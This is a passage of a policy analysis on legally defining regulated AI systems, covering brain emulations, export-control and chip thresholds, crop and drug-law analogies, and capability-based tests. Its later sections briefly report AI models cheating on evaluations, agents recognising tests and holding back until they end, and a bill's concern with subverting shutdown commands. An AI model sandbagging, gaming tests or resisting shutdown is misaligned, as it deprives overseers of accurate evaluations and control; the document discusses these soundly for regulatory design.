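Measuring speed and the number of copies avoids most of these problems. An operator can compare the emulation's internal clock with an ordinary one and report how many years of experience its copies have in total each calendar year. For instance, 200 copies running at five times human speed have 1,000 years of experience a year. The figure does not depend on the hardware or the emulation's level of detail, and the operator knows it in advance because the operator decides how many copies to run. An emulation of a brilliant chemist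 counts the same as any other, so a law should use the figure to decide who must report and undergo assessment, not how dangerous an emulation is.

Early emulations would need so much memory that outsiders could check on them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain would take 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron. At that rate, a human emulation would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, enough to fill about 4,500 to 9,000 graphics chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each. A company could hardly hide a hundred copies, but hiding them would become easier as memory got cheaper, or if copies of one person could share most of their data.

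Validated behaviour is closer to what matters but harder to turn into a trigger. Sandberg and Bostrom list levels of success that an authority could adapt:

- a brain model that produces basic activity such as sleep and waking
- one with the full range of behaviour and learning typical of its species
- one that resembles a particular brain more than any other
- one that can fill a social role, such as performing every task in somebody's job

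The last would matter most for a law aimed at economic disruption or misuse. But a company could avoid the duty by not doing the tests, and the field has no standard tests yet. Zanichelli and colleagues want standard tests to cover behaviour in a body and responses to deliberate disturbances, as well as predictions of neural activity.

A structural filter could trigger those tests whenever someone builds a model of most of a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, but this would be a poor legal threshold because an operator could fall below it and still keep the whole cerebral cortex. About 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement, so leaving out a sixth of the cerebellum would be enough. A threshold for the cortex alone would be harder to avoid.

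Control of scan data would apply earliest. Scanning a human brain would take a facility comparable to a large chip factory, which an authority could easily find and license before any emulation existed. The licence could require the donor's consent, secure storage, and notice before anyone turned the scan into a working model. The main difficulty is that a working model would be far smaller than the scan and could run without it. The raw images would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, while the 2008 roadmap puts the memory for a spiking emulation at about 8 petabytes, at least 250,000 times less. A thief would need only one copy of the model, so the licence would have to cover every working model derived from the scan, much as security duties now cover a trained model's weights.

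These measures work best together. The scan licence identifies the company, the report on speed and copies shows the authority when the scale of use changes, and behavioural tests determine the safeguards. No legislature needs to enact this scheme now, since human connectomics has mapped only a millionth of one brain. But legislatures could easily stop using "trained" as a condition in general definitions, and require officials to report if anyone demonstrates a working emulation of a mouse brain.

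### When the regulated system may be a person

A successful emulation might have feelings, plans and a strong wish to keep running, so testing it or shutting it down could harm it. Rules for AI models are based on the assumption that a product cannot be harmed in this way. The technical literature mostly leaves this possibility aside. Sandberg and Bostrom include consciousness and personal identity among their levels of success, but decline to examine them because they are poorly understood. Sandberg's *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014) proposes that researchers assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. This principle would apply from the first convincing mouse emulation, long before any human one. The paper also suggests simulating the effect of painkillers during experiments.

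Lawrence Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) argues that there would be good reason to treat an AI as a person if it behaved in the right way and science confirmed that the processes producing its behaviour were similar to those in a human mind. An emulation that worked as intended would meet the second condition by construction, while a language model would be very hard to qualify on that basis.

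Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence. Safety law works best if emulations count as AI systems, but if a court decided that they did, these laws might also prevent them from having any rights. Drafters who widen a definition of AI to cover emulations should therefore apply the wider definition only to safety duties and leave legal status for a separate decision.

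Many product duties raise different concerns if the system is a person. The EU requires adversarial tests of models with systemic risk. For an emulated human, these could amount to interrogation under pressure, repeated on as many copies as the company liked. Detailed documentation of the model could expose private memories. The emergency shutdown in California's November proposals could mean anything from a short pause to death, depending on whether the company keeps the emulation's current state.

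The donor's consent would only partly settle the matter. Current scanning methods need a dead brain, so the law would treat the donor as deceased, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not cover the dead. The emulation would remember agreeing to the scan but might reasonably object to conditions the donor never foresaw. Two copies that began with the same memories could also come to disagree.

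Regulators would still need safety powers. A thousand fast copies of a malicious person would be dangerous whether or not they had rights. The law already restrains people who threaten others, but it gives them hearings, time limits and someone to speak for them, which product law does not. A shutdown order for emulations could include similar protections by requiring the operator to pause the system, preserve its state and bring the case before an independent body within a few days. The emulation would need its own representative there, because the company that owns the hardware may have its own reasons to restart, change or delete it.

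## Three earlier fields where law chose between a technical measure and an effect

Governments had to choose between technical measures and judgements about effects long before they had to define an AI model. American export officials measured how fast a computer could calculate, European law classified modified crops by how breeders had changed them, and drug laws listed forbidden molecules. All three tests worked less well once people could get the same result another way. Canada's crop rules and two drug laws, one American and one British, rely on effects instead, which makes it harder to prove that a rule applies and leaves people less certain about what it covers.

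### Supercomputers, 1992 to 2006

The United States restricts exports of powerful computers because a machine that forecasts the weather can also help to design a nuclear weapon. In the 1990s it measured their performance in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) and required a licence for sales above a limit. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces how that limit rose. The figures below from 1996 onward are for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Military buyers there faced a lower limit until 2000.

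| Year | Limit in MTOPS | Multiple of the 1992 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 1 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 8 |
| 1996 | 7,000 | 36 |
| 1999 (announced) | 12,300 | 63 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 144 |
| 2001 | 85,000 | 436 |
| 2002 | 190,000 | 974 |

The limit doubled about once a year on average. Without the increases, the rule would have covered most new desktop computers by 2004. These ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 definition of a high-performance computer.

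The government justified the 2002 increase by predicting that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, rated at nearly 190,000 MTOPS, would soon be widely available. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that only one of the ten companies the government had named was making such servers. Defense officials told the auditors that they had based the new limit on the market and on what the administration thought it could control, not on military uses. Computers at or below that limit met 98% of the Defense Department's needs. A 2001 government study had concluded that machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese nuclear weapons designers.

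So the limit had come to reflect what people could already buy or would soon be able to buy. The same could happen to the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations if the Commission raised it whenever too many models crossed it. The threshold would still identify the leading models, but would no longer correspond to any particular danger.

Buyers could also link many smaller computers, each below the limit. The State Department thought such clustering had made the controls ineffective, but in an October 2001 analysis the Defense Department concluded that a cluster did not match a single high-performance machine. GAO noted that custom-built clusters could be harder to operate than to build. Regulators of assembled AI systems would face the same difficulty, because they could not tell how well the parts work together by adding them up.

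A government-commissioned study found in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor measure, but Congress wrote it into law two years later, and in 2002 the Commerce Department still maintained that replacing it would take a new statute. The United States replaced it in April 2006, after the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinates export controls, had agreed on a new formula. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula included short, low-precision operations, which overstated the scientific performance of cheap processors by up to a factor of two. It also undervalued vector computers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to many numbers at once.

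The new metric counted only high-precision arithmetic. It multiplied a vector computer's peak speed by 0.9 and any other computer's by 0.3, and the limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. A vector computer therefore reached the limit at about 0.83 trillion actual operations per second, and any other computer at 2.5 trillion.

This was less technology-neutral than MTOPS, because two machines of equal speed could fall on opposite sides of the limit. Officials accepted that because a computer's design was good evidence of its military value. They had also considered counting processors or including memory and connection speeds, but found every alternative either hard to define or dependent on more confidential data from manufacturers. The new limit also had to be raised. According to a comment in the bureau's 2023 chip rule, it had reached 29 by then and would soon be 70, more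 than 90 times the 2006 limit. Ignoring low-precision arithmetic also became a weakness, because most AI training uses it.

### Chips designed to fit the rule

In October 2022 the bureau introduced separate controls for AI chips. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it reached both a processing score of 4,800 and a connection speed to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second. The processing score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gave it a score of 4,992, and its connection speed was exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

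About a month later, Nvidia had a version for China, the A800, with the same processing speed but a connection speed of 400. It later made the H800 from its newer H100 in the same way. Both chips were legal and still very useful for training AI.

The government took a year to respond. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set out a new test that no longer included connection speed, according to National Law Review (2023). Dropping connection speed was enough to cover the A800, whose processing score was already above 4,800. Officials credited a new measure, performance density, according to Export Compliance Daily, but it is mainly useful against smaller chips. Performance density is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip that scores only 1,600 now needs a licence if its density is at least 5.92,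 because otherwise a buyer could get three such chips instead of one that scores 4,800.

Nvidia designed around that rule as well. Its H20 scored about 2,370 with a density of about 2.9, just under a second pair of limits at 2,400 and 3.2. It had very fast memory, which matters most when a finished model is generating answers. The government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, and a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) rule then made memory speed part of the test. But that rule also relaxed the policy, so chips that score below 21,000 and have memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second can now get a case-by-case review for China instead of a presumption of refusal.

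Export controls also briefly used training compute as a measure. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes a January 2025 rule that required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The government never enforced it and rescinded it in November 2026.

The rule that replaced it addresses a gap that no chip metric could close, which is that a Chinese company could rent restricted chips in another country. The bureau had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had itself supported a bill to give it this authority, apparently because it thought it needed one. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data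 centre that gives such a company access to a total processing score above 12 million. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together if they share resources or workloads. The limit is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, by an estimate that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays. For 16-bit arithmetic it comes to:

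12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations per second

At that rate, a customer would need about five months to reach the EU's training threshold of 10^25 operations and more than four years to reach the US states' threshold of 10^26. Real training runs would take longer, because chips never sustain their rated speed. The limit constrains large developers, but a company could apparently stay below it by renting from several unconnected data centres.

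Chips are easier to regulate than AI models in that they are physical products with published specifications, so an authority can buy one and measure it. The government still took a year to close a gap that Nvidia had found in a month. An AI developer can change its training method without designing new hardware, and outsiders may never learn that it did. But Nvidia stood to lose a large market if its chips exceeded the limit, while a developer that crosses California's threshold mostly has to publish documents, so it has much less reason to redesign its product.

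### Crops defined by how breeders made them

Critics of the EU's law on genetically modified organisms mainly say that it covers too much. Directive 2001/18 applies to an organism if someone has altered its genetic material in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. Anyone who wants to grow or sell such a crop needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment, and has to label and trace the product. The directive exempts mutagenesis, in which breeders use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations in plants and keep the useful results.

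Gene editing can make one chosen mutation without leaving any foreign DNA in the plant. Breeders hoped it would count as mutagenesis, but a group of French organisations led by the farmers' union Confédération paysanne argued that it should not be exempt. In July 2018 the Court of Justice agreed (case C-528/16) and limited the exemption to techniques that breeders had conventionally used in a number of applications and had a long safety record. An edited plant therefore needs authorisation, even though a plant with the same mutation from radiation, probably along with many unplanned ones, does not.

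This test is clear to breeders, who know which technique they used, but much less useful to an inspector checking imported grain. The European Network of GMO Laboratories reported in 2019 that a laboratory might find a small change in a plant's DNA but be unable to prove that editing had caused it, because the same change could arise naturally. The authorities then have to rely on paperwork. An AI regulator would have a similar problem with a distilled model, because its file does not record how many operations produced the model or which other models it learned from.

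Canada instead regulates plants with novel traits, whatever technique produced them. Under its Seeds Regulations, a trait is novel if it is not substantially equivalent, in use and safety, to those of plants of the same species already grown in Canada. Assessors consider whether the plant could become a weed, pass its genes to wild relatives or harm other organisms. In the 1990s they reviewed herbicide-tolerant canola that the EU directive would have exempted because breeders had produced it by mutagenesis.

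Canadian plant breeders have to judge for themselves whether a trait is new enough to need an assessment, and they may not know until well into a breeding programme. *Regulatory Barriers to Innovative Plant Breeding in Canada* (Smyth et al., 2020) surveyed breeders and reported that the rules discouraged some innovative work. In 2023 the Canadian Food Inspection Agency issued new guidance to make the novelty test more predictable. The guidance confirmed that gene editing alone does not bring a plant under the rules.

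The EU is now moving partway towards Canada's approach. The Commission proposed new rules for edited plants in July 2023, and negotiators for Parliament and the member governments reached a provisional agreement in December 2025. Plants in the first of two categories would count as equivalent to conventional ones, although their seed would carry a label. In the Commission's proposal, a plant qualified for this category if it had no more than 20 changes of certain kinds, such as replacing or inserting up to 20 letters of DNA. Other edited plants would remain under the rules for genetically modified organisms. The agreement still needed formal adoption, and under the proposal the new rules would apply two years after entering into force. Until then, the 2018 ruling would continue to govern edited crops.

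The limit of 20 changes is another technical proxy, and the French food safety agency ANSES criticised its scientific basis. One change can disable an important gene, while 20 others may do nothing. The negotiators partly addressed this by excluding herbicide tolerance and production of a known insecticide from the first category, however few changes they take. The AI Act could use the same structure, with a count for most models and a short list of abilities that override it.

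Breeders usually know a plant's new trait because they set out to create it. Developers of general AI models often discover what a model can do only after training it, and users may discover more after release. A Canadian-style duty to report anything novel would therefore need an accompanying duty to test. Mistakes also have different consequences. If the EU's crop law covers a harmless edited tomato, a breeder loses time and money, whereas a compute threshold that misses a dangerous model leaves the public without the law's protection.

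### Drugs that resemble a listed drug

Drug laws traditionally list substances by chemical name. A laboratory can identify a listed molecule almost beyond dispute, and anyone can check whether a substance is on the list, including a chemist who wants to sell one that isn't. Around 1979, drug dealers in California began selling alpha-methylfentanyl, a slightly altered version of the opioid fentanyl. After the authorities listed it, other variants appeared. The EU's drug monitoring agency counted 101 new psychoactive substances in 2014.

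Congress responded in 1986 with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act. The Act treats an unlisted substance meant for human consumption as a prohibited drug if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug on one of the two strictest lists. Most courts also require that the substance's effect on the nervous system be substantially similar or greater, or that the seller claimed or intended such an effect.

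Chemists have no agreed measure of substantial similarity. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal court in Colorado found the Act unconstitutionally vague as applied to a drug called AET, after experts disagreed about its structure. Other courts have left the question to juries, and one jury's verdict on a substance does not bind the next. Many sellers also labelled their packets "not for human consumption".

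Stephen McFadden sold stimulants as bath salts with labels of this kind. He was convicted after the judge told the jury, in effect, that he need only have known that people would consume the stimulants. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that this was not enough. Prosecutors must show either that the defendant knew the substance was illegal, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act. The Court added that this requirement reduces any vagueness problem, because it protects people who knew neither.

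An AI law that covered any model "with similar capabilities" to models above a compute threshold, as the Transformer piece suggested, would resemble the Analogue Act. Courts might well accept it on the same condition, that the developer knew what its model could do. But a developer could then avoid liability by not testing the model. Drug dealers are less able to remain ignorant of what their product does, because their customers buy it for its effect.

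Congress has since gone back to a technical definition for the most dangerous group. In July 2025 it permanently prohibited fentanyl-related substances as a class, defined by specific changes to the fentanyl molecule. The rule covers variants that nobody has made yet, and a laboratory can check whether a sample fits the definition. No equivalent exists for AI models, because nobody can predict from a model's structure what it will be able to do.

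### Britain's ban on psychoactive effects

The United Kingdom went further than the Analogue Act by dropping chemical structure from the test altogether. Its Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 makes it an offence to produce or supply any substance for its psychoactive effect. A substance is psychoactive if it affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Because this definition would cover everyday products such as coffee, the Act exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food and medicines. It also exempts drugs already illegal under the older lists, which remain in force.

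The government's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs warned ministers in 2015 that laboratory tests could not unequivocally prove that a substance was psychoactive. A test can show that a substance acts on a receptor in the brain, but only people can report what it feels like, and usually nobody has formally studied those experiences. Prosecutors have therefore relied on expert witnesses to connect the laboratory results to the effect on a person.

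Most of the court disputes have been about nitrous oxide, or laughing gas. In August 2017 two trials collapsed because the gas has medical uses and so appeared to be an exempt medicine. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument in *R v Chapman* later that year, since the defendants had not been supplying the gas for medical treatment. In *R v Rochester* (2018), the defence argued that the gas affected the nervous system only indirectly, but the court held that an indirect effect was enough. This cast doubt on the government's earlier view that poppers, another inhalant, were legal because they work indirectly.

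The Home Office reviewed the Act in November 2018 and found that shops had largely stopped selling these drugs openly and that use among adults had fallen. But street dealers had taken over much of the trade, and use remained a problem among homeless people and prisoners. A before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the fall the Act caused, but its effect on shops is convincing because they had depended on selling legal products. The broad definition worked best against visible businesses, which in AI would be companies that sell access to their models, not people who run open models at home.

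The Act also carries lighter penalties than the older drug laws. The maximum sentence for supply is seven years, compared with life for the most serious listed drugs, and possession for personal use is legal outside prison. Lighter penalties make sense when the result of a legal test is harder to predict. An AI law could use an effect-based clause to require notification and testing, and keep heavy fines for clearer breaches.

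In November 2023 the government added nitrous oxide to the older lists, which made possession for recreational use an offence. Prosecutors no longer had to argue about how the gas affects the brain. People had inhaled it for amusement since about 1800, so its effect was hardly in doubt, but the effect-based law had still led to two appeals over it in two years. An AI model's abilities would be harder to establish in court, because they also depend on how someone prompts it, which tools it can use and how long it runs.

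## Measured capability as the legal test

A capability trigger applies a law to an AI system when tests show that the system can do certain things. Unlike a count of training operations, it would treat a distilled model, a group of specialist systems or an emulated brain like any other system with the same test results. But a legislature has to decide which results matter, and the regulator then needs results reliable enough to defend in court.

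### Comparing a system with the leaders

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are at most a year behind the best on a wide range of tests of general ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, similarly defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months", judged by conventional benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities.

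The Forum's definition covers only models, while Brundage and colleagues deliberately include systems. Land's combination of existing models, which solved more visual puzzles than any of them did alone, could therefore count as frontier AI under their definition but not under the Forum's. The Forum's definition is easier to apply because it compares a model with others that the public has used for a year. Brundage and colleagues compare a system with the state of the art, which might be an unreleased model whose abilities only its developer knows. Nobody else could then tell how far behind it another system is.

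Neither definition names the benchmarks or explains how to combine them. Brundage and colleagues wanted a definition that would keep research and policy discussion focused on what systems can do. They concede that thresholds based on compute, revenue or spending are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which helps to explain why legislatures prefer them. They accept that their definition leaves out a narrow system that is dangerous but scores poorly on general ability, and suggest that a law could add separate thresholds for particular risks.

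### Naming the danger

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) examines what such thresholds need and covers eight kinds of risk, including biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human oversight, deception and discrimination. The Seoul commitments let a company define its thresholds by ability, estimated risk, safeguards or context, but somebody must be able to assess whether a model has crossed them.

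That requirement is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose a law covers any model that substantially helps an untrained person to make a pathogen. Raman and colleagues recommend measuring that help against a suitable base case, which here might be what the same person could do with a search engine. If 10% of volunteers complete a harmless practice task with the search engine and 25% with the model, the success rate rises by 15 percentage points and is two and a half times as high. If the figures are 1% and 4%, it rises by only three points but quadruples. The law would have to specify whether "substantially" refers to the difference between the rates or their ratio.

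Raman and colleagues also consider a model's ability an imperfect proxy for risk. Some researchers would rather define thresholds by how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. For rare catastrophes, though, such estimates depend on debatable assumptions and tend to produce a very broad range instead of a clear cutoff. Ability is the more practical legal test if the threshold is low enough to leave a margin for error.

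### Counting unsupervised actions

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes regulating AI agents by how long they act without human involvement, regardless of how they were made. Developers can recognise and rule out a single harmful action while building an agent. A few actions in a row are probably not much riskier, but nobody can be sure about thousands of actions that an agent has chosen to reach a goal. In the simplest version of the rule, an agent may take T actions in a row only once people know from experience that sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk, so the permitted length would increase one step at a time.

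This is more a limit on use than a test of ability, which makes it easier to apply. An operator knows in advance how many actions it will allow and can count the agent's actions from its logs. Osogami also points out that an agent can observe its own actions, while nobody can observe the whole state of the world those actions affect.

Counting actions is the weak point, because an agent that starts a program has taken one action, though the program may then do a million things. Operators could also divide a task among many agents. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions in the July attack, which involved about 700 agents, or an average of about 24 actions each. A rule could add together the actions of cooperating agents, but it would then also cover software that sorts a million invoices. Osogami would allow longer sequences that are similar enough to ones with a safe record.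 This could exempt the invoice software, but regulators would have to define similarity.

### The superintelligence ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill applies the pause to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a figure the department's head would adjust every year. The ban depends on a system's ability rather than on its training compute.

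Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes the sponsors' definition. An AI is superintelligent if it either "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

The first alternative was broader three weeks earlier. Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many current models arguably match an ordinary person at a broad range of tasks, so that wording might have banned products already on sale. The later version reduces this risk by requiring the AI to exceed human performance in most domains. But it drops the clause on easy modification, which would have covered a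 model that needed only a little more training to qualify.

Neither version specifies which humans the AI must outperform. An AI that outperforms the average adult in most domains may already exist if the domains mainly involve working with text. Outperforming the best specialist in each domain is a far higher standard. According to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*, Caleb Max, who heads an industry-friendly policy group, objected that some executives could say they had already crossed the threshold, which he thought would make the bill a ban on AI in practice.

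ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, praised the second alternative because it does not require legislators to predict how a dangerous system will work. The wording is as technology-neutral as any on offer, but it is almost impossible to test because nobody can safely let a system try to overthrow a government. The bill's lists of more specific abilities are more useful here because they include two that a laboratory can build tests for: automating AI research, as TRT Haber reports, and subverting shutdown commands, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

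A vague threshold is a more serious fault when crossing it can lead to prison. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports a maximum sentence of 20 years for some violations, and The Standard adds that individuals would have to act recklessly. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would normally need to show that an engineer knew of a substantial risk of crossing the threshold and ignored it, which is difficult if experts cannot agree where the threshold is.

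### When two systems are equally general

A technology-neutral law should treat two systems alike if they are comparably general, however companies built them. Testers would first have to choose tasks that do not favour one design. Written exams suit language models, which are trained on millions of documents. An emulated adult might do badly on most of those exams and still learn a new job faster than any language model. The tests should therefore measure the ability to learn something unfamiliar as well as recall, and let each system receive the task in any form it can use.

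Averages can also hide large differences in range. The invented systems below took tests in ten fields, and all three have the same average.

| System | Average score | Fields with at least 60 | Fields with at least 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 70 in every field | 70 | 10 | 0 |
| B: 94 in seven fields, 14 in three | 70 | 7 | 7 |
| C: 85 in five fields, 55 in five | 70 | 5 | 5 |

If a law covers systems that pass in most fields, a pass mark of 60 brings in both A and B, while 80 brings in only B. The study for the Joint Research Centre combines many benchmarks into one score, relying on the tendency of models that do well on one test to do well on the others. This tendency holds for models made in similar ways, but it may not hold for ten specialists behind a router, whose results could look like B's. A single score is therefore least reliable for the unusual systems that a neutral law is supposed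 to cover.

The human baseline has to vary with the task. A system that solved 5% of the research-level mathematics problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 would be far ahead of nearly everyone. Ordinary people do well at the ARC visual puzzles, so a 5% score on them would be very poor. For skilled work, a professional in the field is a reasonable baseline, as long as the law fixes how much time the professional gets.

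Testers should compare whole systems, with the tools and number of attempts that a customer could afford. Two models that score equally on their own may score very differently once connected to a search engine and a program that checks their answers. A definition might read: "Two systems are of comparable generality if, with the tools and computing budget available to their users, they reach a professional pass mark in a similar number of fields on a published list." This wording is cumbersome, but it would let an authority compare an emulation with a language model without considering how either was made.

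### One model, several scores

Even with agreed tasks, a single model can get very different results depending on its harness, the software that connects it to a test, shows it the current situation and carries out its moves. On September 3, 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness that ARC Prize uses to compare companies, and 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed to manage the information a model keeps in view during a long task.

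Both scores are genuine, but a law with an 80% threshold would cover the model under one score and exempt it under the other. The standard harness is fairer for ranking rival companies, but the higher score seems more relevant to a safety law because it is better evidence of what someone could do with the model and suitable software.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete by itself. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, has the model attempt the same ones, and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In simplified form:

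p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. To illustrate, if b is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long as h. A legal limit on the time horizon would therefore have to state the success rate.

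In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. A legal threshold of one 40-hour working week would fall between these estimates, so the scoring method would determine whether the law covered the model. METR also considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the best-known test could not reliably show whether a model had crossed that threshold.

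An authority would do better to record cheating separately than to let it raise or lower a measure of honest work. Using only the strictest scoring would lose evidence, because cheating can itself reveal a dangerous ability. For example, a model that breaks into the scoring program has shown some ability to hack software.

FrontierMath shows how quickly a test can stop being useful. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Google's mathematics workbench reached 48% in May 2026. In June, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, issued a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 in September. The corrections cannot plausibly explain a rise from 5% to 97.6%, but they could easily move a model across a legal threshold near its score.

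If a statute passed in 2025 had set a threshold of 50% on Tier 4, within a year it would have been unclear whether the threshold applied to the original problems or to whichever version was current. By September the test could hardly distinguish the leading models, and Epoch AI declared it saturated.

### Forecasts before training

A developer can calculate training compute before a run begins but can measure a model's abilities only once there is a model to test. By then, thieves may have had a chance to steal it, or employees may have used it internally. Some abilities appear even later, when customers connect the model to new tools.

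Forecasts can fill part of this gap. Developers train small models first and extrapolate from their results, and the European Commission already accepts forecast benchmark scores from providers that contest the presumption of systemic risk. Outsiders have begun to make forecasts too. METR's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex-Max included a projection of the company's future models, based partly on what OpenAI had told METR privately, according to Brundage and colleagues. A legislative outline of November 30, 2026, by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would go further by requiring companies to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or deploy it internally, Common Dreams reports.

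Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project replied that nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. They warned that Amodei's approach might merely give companies a "stamp of approval" to continue dangerous work. The unexpectedly fast progress on FrontierMath supports their doubts. Their criticism is strongest when a forecast can serve as permission to proceed, and matters less if it can only add duties.

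Suppose the legal line is a score of 60 and past forecasts have usually been within eight points of the result. The law could then require developers to secure and report any model forecast to score 52 or more, and lift those duties if the finished model scored below 60. The margin would cover some harmless models for a few months, which is tolerable when developers only have to report them and improve security, but it would be a poor basis for forbidding the training run.

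### Models that nobody tests, or that do badly on purpose

If duties begin when a test reveals a dangerous ability, a developer can avoid them by not running the test. A low compute threshold, such as 10^24 operations, can prevent this if it triggers only a duty to test. A training run of that size costs about $700,000 at Heim and Koessler's optimistic chip price, so basic automated tests would add little to the cost. Testing for biological dangers requires experts and is much more expensive.

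This approach keeps compute in the law, but test results would decide which safeguards a company needs. It would still miss emulations, hand-written expert systems and small biological models. To cover these, the authority would need the power to order tests on any system it has reason to suspect, and a lower compute threshold for biological models.

A developer can also test badly. It might give the model too little time or withhold a useful tool, and then report truthfully that the model failed. Even an honest failure proves less than a success. If a model has a 1% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is:

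0.99^n

After 100 attempts, that is still about 37%. Testers would need about 300 attempts to bring it down to 5%, and someone who wants to misuse the model may make thousands.

Giving a model more attempts does not reveal its full ability if it deliberately holds back. Osogami warns that advanced agents may recognise a test and behave harmlessly until it is over, or until a set date. A low score should therefore not automatically exempt a model when there is other evidence of ability, such as high scores on related tasks or reports from users. Testers can also train a copy of the model on the dangerous task to see how well it can perform. OpenAI did this with its openly released gpt-oss model, and outside experts commented on the method before release.

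Independent evaluators have less reason than the developer to accept a convenient result, but they depend on the developer's cooperation. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies take part voluntarily and negotiate the terms, so an evaluator that publishes unwelcome findings may worry about losing access to the next model. Direct payment by the developer creates a similar conflict. Paying evaluators through insurers or a fund run by the regulator could reduce that conflict, but there is little evidence yet on how well either arrangement works.

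Amodei's outline includes evaluators who work inside a company with "employee-like access", and independent tests that could lead the government to block a model. This access would make weak testing much easier to notice, but it would not guarantee that the company was telling the truth. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

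### A standard that moves with the frontier

Relative definitions don't need regular amendment, because the threshold rises as the best systems improve. A company may see this as a rule that its competitors can change without warning, though how much warning it gets depends on the wording.

Suppose the best widely available model scored 60 in January 2026 and 80 in January 2027. The Forum's definition requires a model to outperform those that were in wide use a year earlier, so the threshold is 60 in January 2027 and 80 in January 2028. A company planning a model in early 2027 therefore knows the threshold for the next twelve months, as long as the tests stay the same. The EU's "high-impact capabilities" standard refers to the most advanced models at the time, so a rival's release can change the comparison immediately.

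A model that scores 70 would count as a frontier model throughout 2027 but not in 2028, though it would be no safer. This is acceptable if the law covers new and poorly understood abilities, but a mistake if it covers help with biological weapons, because the existence of a better model does not make an attack less harmful. Thresholds for specific dangers should therefore be absolute, while duties to study the newest systems can follow the frontier.

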